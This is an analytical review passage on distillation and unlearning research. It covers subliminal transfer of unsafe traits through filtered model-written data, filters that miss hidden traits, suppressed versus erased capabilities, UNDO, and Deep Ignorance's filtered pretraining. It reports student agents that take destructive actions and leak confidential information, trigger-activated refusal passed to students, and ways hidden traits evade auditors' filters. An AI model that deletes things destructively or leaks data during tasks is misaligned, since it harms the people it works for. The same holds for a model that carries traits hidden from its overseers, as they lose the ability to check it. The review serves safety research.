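The strength of the effect depended on the share of biased examples and hardly at all on their number. A set of 5,000 examples with 2,000 biased ones had as strong an effect as a set of 10,000 with 4,000. Mixing in text from other sources should therefore weaken it.

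### Agents trained on cleaned-up records

Developers often train one AI agent on records of another's work. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 8B teacher on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as recording the results of a test. A filter removed every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns for words like "delete", "purge" and "wipe".

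The researchers gave the students 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account with unusual login activity. In one version the student only wrote a plan. In another it could look things up first, and its tool calls took effect in a simulated system.

| Model | Plans that chose a destructive action first | Simulations that ended with something destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2% | 6.4% |
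| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained to take reversible actions on the same tasks | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

In the planning test, comparing the student with the original model overstates the effect. All three teachers wrote short plans that went straight to one action, and learning to write that way made even the control students more destructive. The simulation gives better evidence, because the deletion teacher's student remained about 23 points above the nearest control.

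The size of the effect is very uncertain. Across three training runs, the planning rate was 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. After the researchers removed a single plan from one training set, that student's rate went from 8.8% to 27.8%. Transfer to a Qwen student was weaker. Its rate was 25.5%, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen, and one of its three runs fell below the original. A teacher that deleted things only after a trigger phrase did not pass this behaviour to its students, though the teacher's training had been weaker.

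Some of the signal may have come from the filter itself. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the deletion teacher's plans but at most 3 of each control teacher's 400. For some tasks no plan survived, so the tasks left in the data depended on what the teacher tended to delete. An auditor who checked each remaining plan would find nothing wrong. The filter can't be the whole explanation, because with larger models it kept most of the plans and the behaviour still passed through.

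Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, studied a case closer to ordinary synthetic data, in which the generator followed a prompt and had no special training. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records of agents at work, some of which included harmful steps such as killing another program's process. Gemini then removed those steps to produce a filtered set. A third set was harmless from the start. Dixit trained Llama 3.3 70B on each set and tested the resulting models as agents with an opportunity to leak confidential information.

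The original model leaked in 4.6% of trials. Training on the harmful records raised this to 24.9%, and training on the filtered records raised it to 24.6%. Records that were harmless from the start raised it to 15.5%. ToolACE, a public set of tool-use examples, raised it to 7.3%, a rough indication of the effect of fine-tuning alone.

Dixit concludes that the harmful intent had spread throughout the records. But the filtered records still differed visibly from the harmless ones, which may be a simpler explanation. The filter's instructions required Gemini to keep each record's system prompt unchanged, and that prompt listed the agent's tools, including those for monitoring other programs and resources.

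The choice of generator also seemed to matter. Harmless records by Claude 3.7 Sonnet led to leaking in 11.0% of trials and Gemini's in 15.5%, although both generators had the same tasks and instructions. The difference is barely larger than the statistical uncertainty, and each figure comes from repeated runs of one scenario. The trained models showed no scheming in a separate set of tests, so the harm was narrow.

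### How much of the change reaches the student

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how transfer grows as the teacher gets worse. They weakened a teacher's refusals by subtracting a steering vector, with strength $\alpha$, from its activations. The teacher then answered harmless prompts, and a student with the same base model trained on the answers. If $T_\alpha$ and $S_\alpha$ are the shares of harmful requests that the teacher and student comply with, the transfer ratio is

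$$\tau(\alpha) = \frac{S_\alpha - S_0}{T_\alpha - T_0}$$

where $S_0$ belongs to a control student of the unsteered teacher. A ratio of 0 means that nothing passed, and 1 means that the student changed as much as its teacher.

| $\alpha$ | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Ratio | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 6% | – | 1% | 2% | – |
| −0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
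| −0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| −0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| −0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

The Llama 2 student stayed safe until its teacher had lost almost all its refusals, while the Qwen student became steadily less safe. A developer who tested a mildly compromised Llama generator would have found no transfer and could have wrongly concluded that a more compromised one would show none either. By the same measure, the letter-counting student with a matched control had a ratio of 0.25.

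These ratios may include some ordinary imitation. The prompts were harmless, but the filter removed only repetitive and failed answers, so a change in tone could have stayed in the data. Unlike the chess experiment, the study also lacks a control with a random steering vector.

### What the filters caught

Filters that check meaning work well when the problem is visible in individual examples. A judge model told what to look for caught every example in several known attacks, including a set of answers that built up a Hitler persona and harmless-looking answers that followed a secret code. Such filters also remove text that states facts about a topic, which is the most direct way for a forget or retain set to teach it.

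The filters did much worse on Draganov and colleagues' data, where none flagged more than 5.8% of the biased answers. This is partly because GPT-5.1-mini had already screened the data before it served as the judge. The table shows how often students named the subject after a random tenth of the data was removed, after a fully informed judge filtered the data, and after GPT-5.1-mini rewrote every answer.

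| Student and subject | Random tenth removed | Informed judge | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, UK | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, UK | 36% | 32% | 52% |

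Rewriting cut the rate by more than half in four of the eight cases, so Draganov and colleagues understate its effect when they call the reductions marginal. However, it never brought the rate to zero, and in one case the rate rose. Rewriting also means that the data comes from another model, which has its own tendencies.

A stricter judge didn't help with the agents either. Dang and colleagues had a language model reject any plan that even hinted at disposing of something. The model removed one plan in 1,200, and the average rate of destructive choices did not fall.

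Weckbecker and colleagues tried a filter that ignores the meaning of the training data and uses gradients to estimate how much each piece contributed to a behaviour. For a preference for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B, the top-scoring 10% of tokens had as much effect as the whole dataset, so the method had found the tokens that caused the preference. It was less reliable for other animals and models, and removing whole examples had almost no effect in most tests on OLMo. The developer also has to know which behaviour to look for.

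*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tries to reconstruct the teacher's system prompt from the data. It approximately recovered the prompt even from data that had barely changed the student. A developer could use this method to detect a teacher's trait before any student shows it, but the method is limited when the trait came from fine-tuning, because there is then no prompt to recover.

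None of these filters applies when the generator supplies only scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained student models on the students' own outputs, with a judge model grading each one. The judge's hidden trait passed to the student in 17 of the 48 set-ups, including some where the student wrote only numbers.

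## Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that distilling an unlearned model is a good way to remove a capability, as long as the student doesn't start from the teacher's weights. This seems risky because the teacher may still have the removed skill in its weights, and a model that has a skill can strengthen it in another model through harmless text. Alex Cloud, who led the first study of subliminal learning, is a co-author.

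### A model that only looks ignorant

The formal goal of unlearning is to approximate a model that never saw the forget data. Lee and colleagues trained such a model, which they call the oracle, so they could aim at the goal directly. They used small models with the architecture of Google's Gemma 2 and two tasks. The language task removes Korean and keeps English, and the arithmetic task removes multiplication and division and keeps addition and subtraction. The experiment had five steps:

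1. Train a base model on both the wanted and the unwanted material.
2. Train the oracle on the wanted material only.
3. Train the base model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on both kinds of text.
4. Train a model with random weights to match the oracle in the same way.
5. Train the oracle and both students on the unwanted material, and compare how fast they learn it.

Steps 3 and 4 reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions,

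$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v} P_{\text{oracle}}(v\mid x)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{oracle}}(v\mid x)}{P_{\text{student}}(v\mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the text so far and $v$ runs over every possible next token. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and both students brought it close to zero.

In the relearning test, the student that had started from the base model's weights quickly regained Korean or multiplication, while the fresh one learned them about as slowly as the oracle did. The test was severe. It used 500 training steps and took the best result from ten learning rates, and even the oracle reached about 50% on the arithmetic task.

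The first student's capability was *suppressed*, meaning that it no longer showed in the student's outputs but the weights made it easy to recover. A capability is *erased* if the model relearns it no faster than a model that never had it would learn it. TOFU's forget quality compares only outputs, so a model with suppressed knowledge could get a perfect score. *Position* (2026), a critique of how loosely researchers use the term "machine unlearning", makes the same point about output tests in general.

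Lee's later essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, attributes the result to how networks store what they learn. The same weights support many behaviours, and most unlearning methods change them very little, so further training only has to reconnect a structure that is still there. Lee suspects that no method that uses little compute will ever be robust. The experiment supports this for broad capabilities in small models, but narrow facts may be easier to erase, as Lee himself has suggested.

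### A fresh student for an unlearned teacher

The experiment suggests a remedy. A developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method to the base model, then trains a randomly initialized student to match this teacher's outputs on the pretraining text. If the teacher no longer shows the capability, the student has nothing to copy it from.

Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods: RMU, GradDiff and MaxEnt. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain loss. MaxEnt trains the model to give every token equal probability on forget text. The student always relearned more slowly than its teacher, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

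The weakest result came from RMU on the arithmetic task. The base model got 87.5% of addition and subtraction problems right and 86.75% of multiplication and division problems. After MaxEnt, accuracy was 79.5% and 1.25%. With RMU's gentlest setting it was 75.75% and 22.75%, and stronger settings lowered multiplication accuracy further but also ruined addition. The student distilled from the RMU teacher quickly relearned multiplication and division. The distillation text included multiplication problems, so a teacher that still got some of them right could pass the skill on directly.

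MaxEnt came much closer to hiding everything on the language task, where it raised the model's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, and giving them all equal probability would produce a loss of $\ln(256{,}000) \approx 12.45$, so the teacher's predictions contained almost no information about Korean. GradDiff pushed the loss above 30, which means the teacher gave the correct token far less probability than uniform guessing would. Such consistently low probabilities still reveal the correct token in principle, but the student may learn little from them because the divergence gives hardly any weight to tokens that the teacher rates as very improbable.

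A student also copies the damage that unlearning did to its teacher. *DUET* (2026) reports that distilling from a model unlearned by gradient ascent left much of the knowledge meant to be forgotten in place and also reduced the student's general knowledge. Copying only the teacher's behaviour on the forget set worked better, but not as well as the paper's method, which prompts the teacher to withhold the knowledge.

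### Adding noise before distillation

In these experiments, distilling into a fresh student took about as much computation as training a new model on filtered data. Lee and colleagues therefore propose Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), which starts the student from a damaged copy of the teacher. It has three steps:

1. **Unlearn.** Suppress the capability with an ordinary method, giving weights $\theta_{\text{u}}$.
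2. **Noise.** Copy the unlearned model and replace its weights with
$$\theta_{\text{noised}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{u}} + \alpha\beta N$$
where $N$ contains random values of the size normally used to start training a new network.
3. **Distil.** Train the noised copy to match the unlearned model's outputs until it reaches 95% of that model's performance on the retained material, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

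The setting $\alpha$ controls how much of the old weights is removed, and $\beta$ controls the size of the noise that replaces them. With $\alpha = 0$ the copy is unchanged, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is a new random network. Lee and colleagues mostly kept $\beta$ at 0.1 and raised $\alpha$ as far as 0.8.

They measured robustness on a scale from the unlearned model to one trained on perfectly filtered data:

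$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Each $P$ is a model's performance on the unwanted material after the relearning test. If the unlearned model recovers to 80%, the filtered model reaches 50%, and the UNDO model reaches 65%, UNDO's robustness is 0.5.

A larger $\alpha$ made the student more robust but also increased the training it needed to recover. On the language task, even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably, and robustness rose roughly in line with computation. The arithmetic task needed an $\alpha$ of about 0.55 or more. At its strongest, UNDO matched the model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because only the unlearning step uses labels for unwanted text. On both tasks it was more robust than two methods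 designed to resist relearning, sharpness-aware minimisation and representation noising.

The saving in computation may be slightly overstated, because the student only has to reach 95% of the unlearned teacher's performance. The original model scored 87.5% on addition and subtraction, but the MaxEnt teacher had already fallen to 79.5%, so its student could stop at about 75.5%.

Needing only a few labels is also less of an advantage than it sounds. In the forum discussion of Lee and colleagues' announcement, another unlearning researcher pointed out that a developer could use the same labels to train a classifier that filters the whole corpus. Lee replied that unlearning acts on behaviour the developer has already observed, so the developer can keep adjusting the teacher before distilling it, whereas the results of filtering are visible only after training. The critic doubted that this helps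 much, since shallow unlearning can look successful in tests and still fail on the relevant pretraining text.

The same critic called partial robustness "brutally expensive", since a robustness of 0.5 took around 30% of the computation for full retraining. The researchers answered that no such compromise had existed before. They were also surprised that distillation took so much computation, and suspected that they had not tuned it well or had trained the original models too briefly. If so, a large developer might need a smaller fraction of the computation for full retraining.

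Damaging all weights equally may also be wasteful. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that robust unlearning depends on changing the weights that matter for the forget set while sparing those that matter for everything else, and that a large overall change can make unlearning seem robust when it isn't. Lee's essay likewise treats damage as necessary but not sufficient, so a developer still has to run a relearning test afterwards.

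### From toy tasks to WMDP

Dangerous biology is much harder to separate from ordinary biology than Korean is from English, or multiplication signs are from addition signs. So Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on WMDP with Gemma 2 2B, which Google had already trained on 2 trillion tokens.

| | Language | Arithmetic | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 100 million | 300 million | 2 billion |
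| Capability to remove | Korean | Multiplication, division | Hazardous biology or cybersecurity |
| $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the main comparison | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.25 and 0 |
| Distillation text, as a share of the pretraining corpus | About 35% | About 20% | 0.015% |

UNDO made RMU and MaxEnt more resistant to relearning on both WMDP topics. The test was fairly demanding, since the researchers averaged over four training runs and reported the most successful of several attacks on each method.

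But the student's general ability suffered. Its MMLU score was 4.88 points lower on average, and once the researchers accounted for this loss, UNDO's balance between robustness and general ability was similar to that of the other methods. Adding more noise would have cut general ability too much. After distillation, the MMLU score was 0.49 with $\alpha = 0.25$, compared with 0.55 for the original model. It fell to 0.37 with $\alpha = 0.35$ and to 0.25, the score expected from guessing, with $\alpha = 0.6$, the setting that had worked well on the toy tasks.

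Lee and colleagues blame the small amount of distillation. They used 300 million tokens, but the shares needed on the toy tasks would amount to 400 to 700 billion tokens for Gemma. That explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it at that scale. Both the figure of 60% to 80% of the computation and the match with perfect filtering come only from the toy tasks.

Other models also wrote much of the data for the WMDP experiment. Lee and colleagues found that the original forget and retain texts differed so much in style that an unlearning method could tell them apart without learning the topic. They had Google's Gemini Flash turn both into questions and answers in the same format, and reused some of this material in the relearning attacks. Another 29% of the distillation text came from Magpie, a collection of instructions and answers written by various Llama, Gemma, Phi and Qwen models.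 The student learned the unlearned Gemma model's probabilities on this text, so that model was a more important possible source of leakage than the Magpie models, which mainly influenced which contexts the student saw.

### A teacher's probabilities on harmless text

Addie Foote, the paper's second author, gave an example of such leakage in the forum discussion. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that a company has a data centre in city Y. The developer removes every sentence that mentions that site, but keeps a harmless one saying that the company has a data centre in city Z. Given the words "The company's data centre is in", a teacher trained on text about both sites might assign a probability of 0.5 to Z and 0.4 to Y.

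A student that trains on the sentence itself sees only Z. One that trains on the teacher's probabilities has the loss

$$-\sum_{v} P_{\text{teacher}}(v\mid x)\,\log P_{\text{student}}(v\mid x)$$

which is lowest when the student also gives 0.4 to Y. The student learns about the hidden site from a sentence that contains nothing a filter could object to.

Foote used the example to argue for unlearning the teacher instead of only filtering the text. If unlearning lowers the teacher's probability for Y everywhere, the harmless sentence no longer reveals the site. The critic replied that RMU might not lower it everywhere. Roughly speaking, an RMU model produces noise when text looks hazardous and otherwise behaves like the original model. The sentence about Z doesn't look hazardous, so the probability for Y would remain and pass to the student.

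The critic was only about 60% confident in this account. Foote expected the small changes that unlearning makes on harmless text to be important, but said that the team had not run the experiment. A researcher could measure these changes fairly easily by giving the original and unlearned models the same harmless sentences and comparing how much probability each model assigns to the forgotten facts.

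Two preliminary experiments suggest the problem is real. Both used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by OpenAI models. In the first, the researchers removed the unwanted stories from the distillation text but did not unlearn the teacher, and the student still did well on them. In the second, they unlearned a small teacher's ability to tell stories about trees, then distilled that teacher into a small student. The student was vulnerable to relearning, and the researchers believe a model trained on filtered data would not have been.

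They published no scores for either experiment. The second is the closest anyone has come to showing leakage from an unlearned teacher, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge passed through stories about trees or through other stories. Filtering followed by distillation worked better on the language task, probably because a teacher is unlikely to predict Korean after an English sentence. Hazardous biology is more like the stories, since nearly the same sentences can come before a dangerous fact or a harmless one.

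### Why new weights help against subliminal transfer

A teacher could also pass on a suppressed capability through text unrelated to it. Lee's essay argues that starting the student from random weights prevents this, because subliminal transfer needs a shared starting point. Such a student should be much safer than a copy of the teacher, but Tang and colleagues found some transfer between models with different starting weights, so the protection is incomplete.

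Hadley and Gultepe's explanation suggests how an exception could arise. In their account, a trait can pass only if both models have similar internal structures connecting it to small changes in the output. Shared starting weights provide those structures, but training on similar data might sometimes produce them too. The structures have a good chance of forming in a distilled student, because it trains for a long time on the same kind of text as its teacher and learns directly from the teacher's outputs.

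A noised student has less protection than a fresh one, and UNDO's noise is weaker than its name implies. If the trained weights are about as large as newly drawn random ones, the cosine similarity between the teacher's weights and the noised copy is roughly

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2 + (\alpha\beta)^2}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this cosine similarity is 0.99, where 1 means that the two sets of weights point in the same direction. UNDO therefore mostly shrinks the weights, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that $\alpha$ had a much larger effect than $\beta$. On WMDP they set $\beta$ to zero, so the student started with the teacher's weights multiplied by 0.75 and no added noise.

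The algebra behind subliminal learning suggests that distillation could restore the suppressed capability. The weights of the WMDP teacher and student initially differ by $d = 0.25\,\theta_{\text{u}}$. When this gap is small, a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's never points away from $d$, whatever the training text. Here $d$ leads back to the teacher's full weights, including any part that holds the capability. However, a 25% reduction may be too large for the approximation, and a step that moves the student toward the teacher need not restore that particular part. The slower relearning shows that distillation didn't fully restore it. But a noised student can both keep the capability in its own weights and acquire it from the teacher's outputs, and Lee and colleagues did not measure these effects separately.

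### What studies from 2026 add

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured a removed capability returning through an unlearned teacher's harmless outputs. Dubiński and colleagues transferred skills through unrelated text, but their teachers still had those skills intact. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026), the closest new study, also used teachers with intact skills.

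That study fine-tuned a teacher, Qwen3-1.7B, on one of two science tests, ARC-Challenge or GPQA, then trained students on number lists or answers to general questions that this teacher wrote. One student was the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, which has different weights. The control students learned from a teacher that had not trained on the tests. The table shows the smaller student's accuracy, which was 50.00% on ARC-Challenge and 26.26% on GPQA before training.

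| Distillation data | ARC, control teacher | ARC, trained teacher | GPQA, control teacher | GPQA, trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, sampled tokens | 47.44% | 56.31% | 28.28% | 29.80% |
| Numbers, probabilities | 51.96% | 55.46% | 28.28% | 29.29% |
| General answers, sampled tokens | 49.23% | 57.25% | 26.26% | 31.31% |
| General answers, probabilities | 48.98% | 56.66% | 25.76% | 29.80% |

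The ARC results are more convincing than the GPQA results. The GPQA test has only 198 questions, so the gain through sampled numbers is just three more correct answers than the control. On ARC, the teacher had trained on questions that were not in the test, so the student must have gained something more general than memorised answers. That could be scientific knowledge or just a better way of handling multiple-choice questions. Most of the results also come from a single training run, and the two Qwen models are closely related.

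Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger. This is a closer parallel to a suppressed capability, because the behaviour stays hidden on ordinary text. Students trained on sampled text hardly acquired it. The most effective trigger was made of common words such as "name" and "many". When students instead learned the teacher's probabilities on general questions, a Qwen student the same size as its teacher refused in 69.0% of cases with this trigger, and a Gemma student the same size as its teacher refused in 85.5%. The rates for smaller Qwen and Gemma students were 19.0% and 56.5% respectively. The trigger's words also occurred in the distillation text, which probably exposed the students to part of the behaviour.

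UNDO also trains its students on the teacher's probabilities, so training on sampled text instead might leak less, though it would probably need more data to restore the student's general ability. To measure the leakage, a researcher could start two students with the same random weights and distil into them on the same harmless text, one from an unlearned teacher and the other from an oracle that never had the capability. The researcher would then give both students a relearning test. Lee and colleagues already trained both kinds of teacher for their language and arithmetic tasks.

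## Filtered pretraining and false documents in Deep Ignorance

Lee and colleagues compared their students with a model that had never seen the unwanted material, but they could train such a model only for toy tasks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on pretraining text filtered to remove hazardous biology, so they needed no unlearning method and no forget set in the usual sense. Language models still helped build the filter, and one wrote false documents for a further experiment.

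### What filtering achieved

Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called annealing, on 50 billion tokens richer in scientific papers and instructions. A strong filter removed 8.42% of documents from the first stage and 9.36% from the second. A weak filter treated the first stage the same way but removed only 4.96% of the annealing documents.

The researchers then ran a relearning test, training the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the PubMed papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Every model improved, but the filtered ones stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one. When the researchers instead protected the unfiltered model with representation rerouting (RR), a little of this training undid the protection. Training on WikiText also undid it, but did not improve the filtered models.

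Filtering pretraining data does not stop a model from using dangerous text in its prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of forget papers. The filtered models scored close to chance on these questions without the abstract, but close to the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt.

### How Llama models shaped the filter

The filter's first stage catches any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, drew the terms from WMDP's forget papers. The main text gives the number of papers as 24,453, but according to the appendix Llama processed only the 15,231 set aside for training. It listed specialised terms from each paper, then judged whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if the forget papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences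 in WMDP's biology papers.

The strong filter discards every document the list catches. During annealing, the weak filter instead passes those documents to ModernBERT-Large, a small classifier trained on 198,184 examples.

| Source of the classifier's training examples | To remove | To keep |
|---|---|---|
| Texts from the WMDP collections | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| A Llama model's rewrites of such texts | 45,801 | 18,575 |
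| Web pages that Llama 3.3 70B labelled | 6,485 | 53,051 |

Llama models therefore wrote or labelled 77% of the examples of what to remove. The rewrites turn papers into lectures, articles and exams, because dangerous knowledge on the web doesn't always look like a journal article. It is unclear which model wrote them, since the paper names Llama 3.1 8B in one place and Llama 3.3 70B in another. EleutherAI's blog post on the study, *Deep Ignorance*, points out that the filtering run itself used no large language model.

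### What the filter misses and what it over-removes

The keyword list caught 98% of the held-out documents it should have caught. This is weak evidence of how well it works on the web, because the only web pages in the test were ones the list had already caught, so it couldn't have missed any. The other documents came from the collection that supplied the list's terms. A web page that describes a dangerous method in plain words could get past the list. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filter's accuracy on the real pretraining data, because labelling enough of it would have been too hard.

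Over-removal is easier to estimate. Llama classified about 75,000 web pages that the list had caught and marked only 11% for removal. If those pages were typical, the strong filter removed about eight harmless pages for each one that Llama would have marked. Llama's prompt was also strict, with instructions to flag borderline text and to lean towards flagging technical text about COVID.

The classifier makes similar mistakes. The weak filter removed annealing documents such as a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article on a cancelled basketball tournament, a review of the causes of Crohn's disease and a programmer's question about hiding source code. The main cause is probably the threshold, since the filter discards a document if the classifier rates any part of it more than about 1% likely to be hazardous.

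These errors lowered general test scores only slightly. MMLU accuracy was 44.9% without filtering, 44.8% with the weak filter and 43.2% with the strong one. EleutherAI concludes that removing too little is the more common danger. That may be right for overall ability, but losing what the model might have learned about Crohn's disease would hardly change its score on a broad exam.

The overlap between the filter and the test is a bigger problem. WMDP's forget set includes papers that specialists used to write the test questions, so a keyword list drawn from it should work better on WMDP than on biological hazards in general. The study also can't show how much Llama's own gaps mattered. Four combinations of list and classifier gave similar results, but all of them used Llama's list, and nobody trained a model with a list from another writer.

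### Labelling single tokens

A token-level filter can remove a dangerous sentence and keep the rest of the page. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. For their largest model (1.8 billion parameters), removing medical tokens reduced performance on medical text as much as cutting training computation more than 7,000-fold. Removing whole documents was equivalent to about a 30-fold cut.

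Their labels depend on models even more than Llama's keyword list does. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B into thousands of separate features. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided which descriptions were medical. After a quality check, 600 features remained. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it was next to a medical token and activated any of them, even weakly. They then trained a small classifier on these labels.

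Testing could also miss a gap in the labels. Rathi and Radford used the same labelling to remove unrelated tokens from the text they used to measure medical knowledge. If the labelling missed a kind of medical language, that language would stay in the training data but be removed from the test. Their multiple-choice results are safer evidence because the questions came from existing medical exams, and the filtered models scored close to chance on two of these.

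Rathi and Radford also tested how bad labels affect filtering by flipping some at random. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, though a stricter threshold could compensate with some loss of general ability. Random flips are a mild test, however, because a labeller that doesn't recognise one branch of a subject leaves that whole branch in the data. Their labellers were also far more capable than the models trained on the filtered data, an advantage that a developer of the most capable models would not have.

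### Shortcuts in the WMDP questions

A model can earn part of its WMDP biology score without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues gave three models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, whereas independent random guessing would be expected to produce about 20 ($1273 \times 0.25^3$).

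Removing those 405 questions left a cleaned subset of 868. The cleaning may have removed some valid questions, because some options are true statements that a model with the relevant knowledge can recognise without the question. It also kept every question that at least one of the three models got wrong, so some shortcuts probably remain.

A second test, called cloze, never shows the options together. The model scores each answer $a$ to a question $q$ separately, by the average log-probability of its tokens,

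$$s(a\mid q) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|}\log P(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

and the highest score counts as its choice. OpenAI's o3 picked out 197 questions that make no sense in this form, which left 1,076.

| Model | All questions | The 405 shortcut questions | Cleaned subset | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |
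| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

Every score is lower on the cleaned subset, but the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models barely changes in relative terms. The model trained with the strong filter keeps 54% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the full test and 53% on the subset. It scores at chance only on the cloze test. The drop in Llama 3.1's score shows that cloze is also a harder format, so a low score there doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

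These numbers change how the earlier unlearning results should be interpreted. A model that had never seen most of the relevant text still scored about 40% on the full biology test. When Zhu and colleagues used RMU with the expert forget set, Llama 3 fell to 28%, well below the score from always choosing the longest answer. A model that merely lacked the knowledge would probably have scored higher. As on TOFU, RMU seems to have disrupted the model's answers as well as its recall, and with a target of 25%, that disruption counts as better unlearning.

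### False documents written by Claude

If a model benefits from never seeing the truth about a dangerous subject, it might benefit more from learning falsehoods. Anthropic researchers had already changed a model's beliefs by training it on synthetic documents. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite WMDP's biology forget papers in two ways and added the results to the annealing data of a strongly filtered model:

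- In the weak version, Claude kept common knowledge but replaced advanced terms, numbers and names with plausible errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The sample passage calls the anthrax bacterium "cone-shaped" and gives it invented genes.
- In the strong version, Claude kept each paragraph's subject and replaced the rest with school-level vocabulary about cells. In that sample, anthrax is a "mitochondrial virus".

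Neither version of the false documents gave a convincing benefit over filtering alone. In the relearning test, the models regained multiple-choice accuracy slightly more slowly, but on the other evaluations the false documents were more likely to raise the model's score than lower it.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that text full of biological language made the model better at exploiting shortcuts in the questions. This is plausible but doesn't fit the pattern very well, since the only benefit appeared on a multiple-choice test. They also suggest, more convincingly, that Claude's falsehoods didn't agree with one another because it rewrote each paper separately. If 50 papers say that a virus binds to receptor A, and Claude substitutes a different receptor in each, no single wrong answer becomes likely.

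Some true information may also have remained in the rewritten papers. The weak prompt told Claude to leave anything below college level unchanged, and Deep Ignorance doesn't report checking the results for it. Training another copy of the model on Claude's accurate rewrites of harmless biology would have shown whether the falsehoods had any effect beyond that of the biological vocabulary.

### Filtering for harmful behaviour

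Filtering worked much less well at stopping models from obeying harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two instruction-tuned models of 1.7 billion parameters from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). One had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and the other was a baseline. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the baseline to fine-tune into obeying harmful requests, and it was much easier to make obey by including examples of obedience in the prompt. Training on Claude's deliberately incompetent answers to harmful requests was largely ineffective here too, whereas RR worked.

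O'Brien and colleagues infer that filtering can remove precise knowledge but not a tendency, such as willingness to comply. The comparison is loose because the two sets of models also differ in size and training, and perhaps in how much model-written text their training data contained.

Maini and colleagues scored their web data for safety with classifiers, one of which was trained on labels from GPT-4-family models. They then used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite harmful pages into more than 100 billion tokens of safer text, with 12 prompts for formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. One page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation between a parent and child. Models also turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and Llama turned those into moral lessons.

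The *Deep Ignorance* appendix describes the tested model only as trained on filtered data, so it is unclear whether the model was also trained on Llama's rewrites. If it was, the rewrites might partly explain its weakness, and the result would be poorer evidence about filtering.

### Model-written data after a filtered pretraining run

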